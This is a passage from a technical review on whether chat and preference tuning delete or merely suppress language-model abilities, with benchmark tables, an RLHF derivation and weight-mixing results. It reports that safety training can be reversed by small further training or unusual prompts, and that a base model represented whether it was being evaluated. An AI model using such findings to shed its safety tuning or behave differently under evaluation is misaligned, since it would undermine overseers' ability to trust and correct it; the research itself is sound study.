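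Marosi and Antal also ran a test that avoids the problem of speed. They had reversed the training signal in some models to remove the skill, and then resumed ordinary training on data that contained no replies to check. Within 12 steps, these models put 81 to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies rather than on moves that left the king in danger. The control models changed by less than 3 percentage points. Since the data contained no examples to relearn the skill from, it must have remained in the weights while it was suppressed.

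Jain and colleagues made the necessary comparison for both counting and stories. Luo and colleagues included an English-only control when they retrained their bilingual models. The bilingual models recovered French at once if retrained before the internal damage began, and much more slowly if retrained afterwards. For the grammar, Luo and colleagues used a randomly initialised model as the reference. Results from larger models are often more striking but harder to interpret without a control. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), for example, a 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78.9 to 0 after unlearning and returned to 78.2 after retraining.

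Slow relearning does not prove deletion either, because suppression can also cause it. As fine-tuning continued, the grammar models took longer to relearn the missing pairs, even though probes could still read the old knowledge almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had made those pairs less and less probable, and retraining had to undo that first. The lowest-level pairs always took longer to relearn than to learn from random initialisation. *DETER* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which developers suppress a subject throughout pretraining. At about one billion parameters, a model with medicine suppressed needed 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained on data with the medical text filtered out.

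### From toy models to chat models

The toy experiments all show that a model can stop showing an ability long before it loses the mechanism. Luo and colleagues suggest that language models whose suppressed abilities return under new prompts are in this intermediate stage. That is plausible for most chat models, since chat tuning is short compared with pretraining. It is less certain after continued pretraining, which changes the weights much more. But nobody has measured when a full-size chat model starts to lose a mechanism, and the bilingual experiment suggests that the loss could begin early for a skill missing from the tuning data.

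Chat tuning differs from these experiments in ways that could help or harm old mechanisms. Instruction data exercise many skills at once, which should protect common abilities but do little for a rare language or an obscure fact. Unlike the pull on the weights that preserved the grammar, RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model applies to outputs on the training prompts, so it may not protect knowledge that those prompts never use.

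The claim that the original mechanism survives fine-tuning generalizes better than the claim that fine-tuning adds a small, local wrapper around it. A few neurons accounted for the change in the counting model, but most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from slight changes across the network.

Relearning also becomes harder to interpret as models improve. Marosi and Antal found that a model learns a withheld skill from less data the further its general training has progressed. They removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, then continued training it on unfiltered text. The model made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. A capable chat model might therefore relearn a deleted skill almost as fast as a suppressed one. Testing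 this properly would require pretraining the model again without the skill.

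## Why capabilities survive preference tuning, and when they do not

In the toy models, suppression came long before the mechanism was lost. In full-size models, we can first measure how much chat tuning reduces ability by comparing benchmark scores between stages of tuning, because the developers of some open models have published a checkpoint from each stage.

### Scores at each stage of tuning

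In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama 3.1 base models with instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows some of the scores. PopQA tests factual recall, DROP tests reasoning over a passage, MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval contains programming tasks. The safety score is the average of six tests.

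| Benchmark | 8B, instructions | 8B, DPO | 8B, final | 70B, instructions | 70B, DPO | 70B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
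| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO raised both models' mathematics scores and lowered some others by two or three points. The larger model scored lower on PopQA and DROP, and the smaller one on HumanEval. The largest drops were in safety, which instruction tuning had trained directly. The 405B model's MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 with DPO, then rose to 67.3 in the final stage.

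Some of the gains in mathematics could be new learning rather than an existing ability that tuning brought out. More than a third of the instruction-tuning prompts were mathematical, and the final stage trained the models on GSM8K and MATH problems.

The preference data also affects which scores rise. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares several preference datasets on the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B. DPO with the Tulu data raised GSM8K by 13.2 points and MMLU by 1.2. DPO with a dataset of code preferences raised GSM8K by only 3.3 points and lowered GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 2.1.

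None of these comparisons includes the base model. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 base models with their chat versions on 21 datasets. Every prompt contained worked examples, so the test measures in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from such examples. The chat version scored lower in 9 of the 18 pairs. Llama-2 70B fell from 64.8 to 60.9 and OLMo 2 7B from 55.7 to 55.4, while Llama-3.1 8B rose from 59.3 to 61.2. All five pairs from Llama 3.1 or later improved, so chat tuning doesn't always reduce in-context learning.

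### Losses that an average hides

A model's average score can stay the same after training even if the model loses some correct answers and gains others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards. They covered nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the highest rates in the culture and knowledge groups, and substantial gains in mathematics. The culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

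These rates probably include a lot of noise. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest gets 70% right, 10% by luck. If we test the same model again and it guesses afresh, three quarters of its lucky answers will be wrong, so 7.5% of all questions will look forgotten. Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing by multiplying the share of lucky answers by the overall error rate, which gives 10% × 30% = 3%. After that correction, 4.5% of questions still look forgotten, even though the model hasn't changed. Testing each model twice would give a better baseline.

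A model may also know an answer and not give it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that DPO increased the number of factual claims by OLMo 3 7B that the evidence supported, but also increased refusals. A benchmark that marks refusals as wrong would make some of them look like lost knowledge. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models that repeated themselves or didn't follow the format of the examples. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 72B, for instance, scored 34.2 on DROP, less than half the score of most models of similar size.

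### Why the objective leads to suppression

The objective of preference tuning gives a reason to expect small losses. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, call the model in training the policy, written $\pi$, and the model it should stay close to the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model. For a prompt $x$ and possible responses $y$, RLHF tries to maximise

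$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

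$$-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by reward. DPO's loss comes from the same formula.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives an insulting response with probability 20%, whose reward is 0.5 lower than that of every other response. The formula multiplies the insulting response's weight by $e^{-0.5/0.1} = e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067. Normalising then gives it a probability of 0.00135 / (0.8 + 0.00135), or about 0.17%. If all responses to a prompt have the same reward, the factors cancel and the probabilities do not change.

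The optimum thus suppresses the response without eliminating it, but the difference hardly matters on this prompt alone, because lowering the response's probability to zero would reduce the objective by less than 0.0002. The stronger argument against deletion is that other prompts need the same computation.

Suppose the computation also produces a useful answer on a second prompt, where that answer has a probability of 90% and all responses receive the same reward. If tuning deleted the computation, the responses that share the other 10% would have to take up all the probability. The KL divergence would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, which gives a penalty of 0.23 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppressing the insult on the first prompt improves the objective by only about 0.08. If both prompts count equally, deletion makes the total worse, while a gate that closes only on the first prompt keeps the full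 gain.

### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation describes the best possible policy, and training may stop far from it. DPO can even move the model away from the reference without changing the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers. Lowering the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 20 gives the same loss as lowering only the rejected answer's by 10. But in the first case the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely, and the probability has moved to text that nobody compared.

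*GroupDPO* (2026) reports a case where preference tuning ruined a model's scores. The researchers trained the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 7B with variants of DPO that use groups of eight answers. With one variant, and without an extra likelihood term in the loss, the model scored 74.2% on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, after 200 steps and zero after 1,139. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 47.7% to zero. When the loss included the extra term and $\beta$ was the same, the final scores were 85.8% and 52.2%.

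A score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing, so the failed model had presumably stopped giving answers that could be graded. The scores don't show whether it could still solve the problems. Briefly retraining it, with a suitable control, would be more informative.

Instruction tuning usually has no KL penalty. It raises the probability of the example answers without comparing the result with the base model, so the derivation doesn't apply to it. This is a large gap, because in Altaf's measurements instruction tuning moved the weights of OLMo 2 1B about 25 times as far as DPO did. The variety of the data, the low learning rate and the short training are more likely to be what protects the base model's abilities at that stage.

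The derivation also concerns only outputs. Two networks that give every response the same probability have the same objective value, even if one has gated a circuit and the other has deleted it and built a replacement. The derivation gives a reason to think that tuning is less likely to remove commonly used abilities, but only experiments on the network itself can show how a model suppressed a response.

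### Partly undoing the weight update

If tuning has weakened an ability, using only part of the weight update might restore it. *RE-Adapt* (2024), by Fleshman and Van Durme, introduced this method under the name partial adaptation. It builds a model with the weights

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

where $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the chat model. No further training is necessary.

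İrsoy and colleagues tried this on their 18 pairs, varying $\lambda$ in steps of one eighth. They also measured each model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares answers to open-ended requests. The table shows how many points the best mixture on the few-shot tasks gained over each original model. The last column shows the difference between that mixture's win rate and the chat model's, in percentage points.

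| Model | $\lambda$ of best mixture | Gain over base | Gain over chat | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.25 | +1.1 | +5.0 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.5 | +2.5 | +3.6 | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5 | +2.2 | +2.5 | −10.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.625 | +3.1 | +1.2 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.625 | +2.4 | +1.4 | −0.9 |

The best few-shot score always came from a $\lambda$ below 1. In 17 of the 18 pairs, a mixture beat both original models, by up to 2.5 points. Some of this advantage is luck, because the best of nine settings was picked on the same data used to report the result. Choosing $\lambda$ on one half of the data and testing it on the other would show how much of the advantage remains.

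The lower scores of some chat models may also reflect their style. Several datasets score an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the scoring script drops "the" and finds one matching word among five. Precision is 0.2 and recall is 1, so the combined score is 0.33, although the reply is correct. Reducing the weight update could raise these scores simply by making replies shorter.

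Even a genuine recovery would be weak evidence that the chat model still had the ability, because the method puts base weights back into the model. If tuning had set the "Paris" head's OV weights to zero, a mixture with $\lambda = 0.5$ would restore them to half their original values. The head would still put 95% of its attention on "Paris" and would copy it at half strength. If tuning had instead gated the head by lowering the attention score of "Paris" from 4 to 0, and the score changed in proportion to $\lambda$, the same mixture would raise the score to 2 and "Paris" would get 71% of the attention. The head starts copying again in both cases, so we can't tell from the recovery whether tuning gated the head or deleted it.

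The method also fails for some models. When Harmon and colleagues mixed even a small share of base weights into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, performance got worse. Mixing OpenThinker3-7B, a model trained on long reasoning, with the chat model it came from often produced repeated words and no final answer, though OpenThinker-7B improved slightly. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights in the failed cases had moved too far apart. This explanation fits the large weight distances that Wang and Altaf measured after continued pretraining, but it means that the success or failure of a mixture doesn't show whether a capability survived or was deleted.

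### The return of pretrained behaviour

Training the chat model's existing weights further avoids this difficulty. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity. They compare a model to two springs in series, a stiff one for the large pretraining dataset and a soft one for the small alignment dataset. A disturbance mostly stretches the soft spring.

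Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses text, since predicting text well and compressing it well are equivalent. They prove that adding a small third dataset to the pretraining and alignment data worsens the model's fit to each of those two, at a rate inversely related to the size of the dataset being fit. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen on the order of 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

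The proof applies to a model trained on all three datasets together, with data that follows a particular statistical distribution. In practice, developers train in sequence and may use no pretraining text in the later stages. The amount of pretraining data can then affect the result only through the weights it has already shaped. The theorem doesn't cover how the weights carry this effect, so it can't show whether any particular circuit has survived.

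In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during instruction tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training on the earlier checkpoints' answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes as small as 0.0002. Ji and colleagues interpret this as resistance to alignment. But the two conditions use different answers as targets, and the loss may be lower because earlier checkpoints' answers are easier to predict.

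In a second experiment, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B to give either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then trained them to do the opposite. Models that had received more of the first training scored better than the others before the reversal but worse after it. Scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (the range tested was 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

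This shows that a little training can reverse a behaviour that tuning taught. It is weaker evidence that the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour, because the second round of data trained them directly towards the opposite behaviour. Training on unrelated data would be a better test, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies closer to this, in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety behaviour. Marosi and Antal's chess models provide the clearest support for a return without direct retraining, because they recovered a suppressed skill from data containing no examples of it.

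*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that some training examples cause more reversion than others, particularly those with large gradients, where the tuned model's predictions differ most from the target. If so, the amount of further training alone is a poor measure of the risk of reversion. The paper starts from elasticity, so it isn't an independent test of the theory.

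### Practical consequences

If tuning has only gated an unwanted behaviour, an unusual prompt or further training may bring it back. Experiments support this for toxicity in GPT-2, where researchers restored it without retraining, and for safety training in the models Ji and colleagues studied. Nobody has shown that ordinary chat tuning deletes a complex capability.

If tuning has gated a skill rather than deleted it, a better prompt may recover the skill. Harmon and colleagues tested this on models that had been given further pretraining on code. Without examples in the prompt, these models seemed to have forgotten a lot, partly because they answered ordinary questions and then wrote code around the answer. With examples, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared. It therefore makes sense to try several prompt formats before concluding that a chat model has lost a skill. Qwen3-0.6B's weaker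 handling of syntax, for example, might look different in formats that Lu and colleagues didn't try.

Gating would also let researchers reuse findings about a base model's components in the chat model, whereas rewiring would require them to search again. Tests of this have covered only a few behaviours. The entity-tracking heads worked almost unchanged in Vicuna, but small circuits for anchoring transferred poorly in several cases. Findings about what a model represents may carry over more reliably than findings about its answers. Laubrock cites research on one model which found that the base version already represented whether it was being evaluated, and that instruction tuning amplified this representation.

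Laubrock also tested how little data it takes to change a model's answers, by fine-tuning on the same data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The added examples improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages, but made it rank human and AI texts the wrong way round on chat messages. A probe trained on news texts in the base model also reversed the ranking on chat messages. In this case, developers could have used the base model to anticipate a mistake that appeared in its answers only after tuning.
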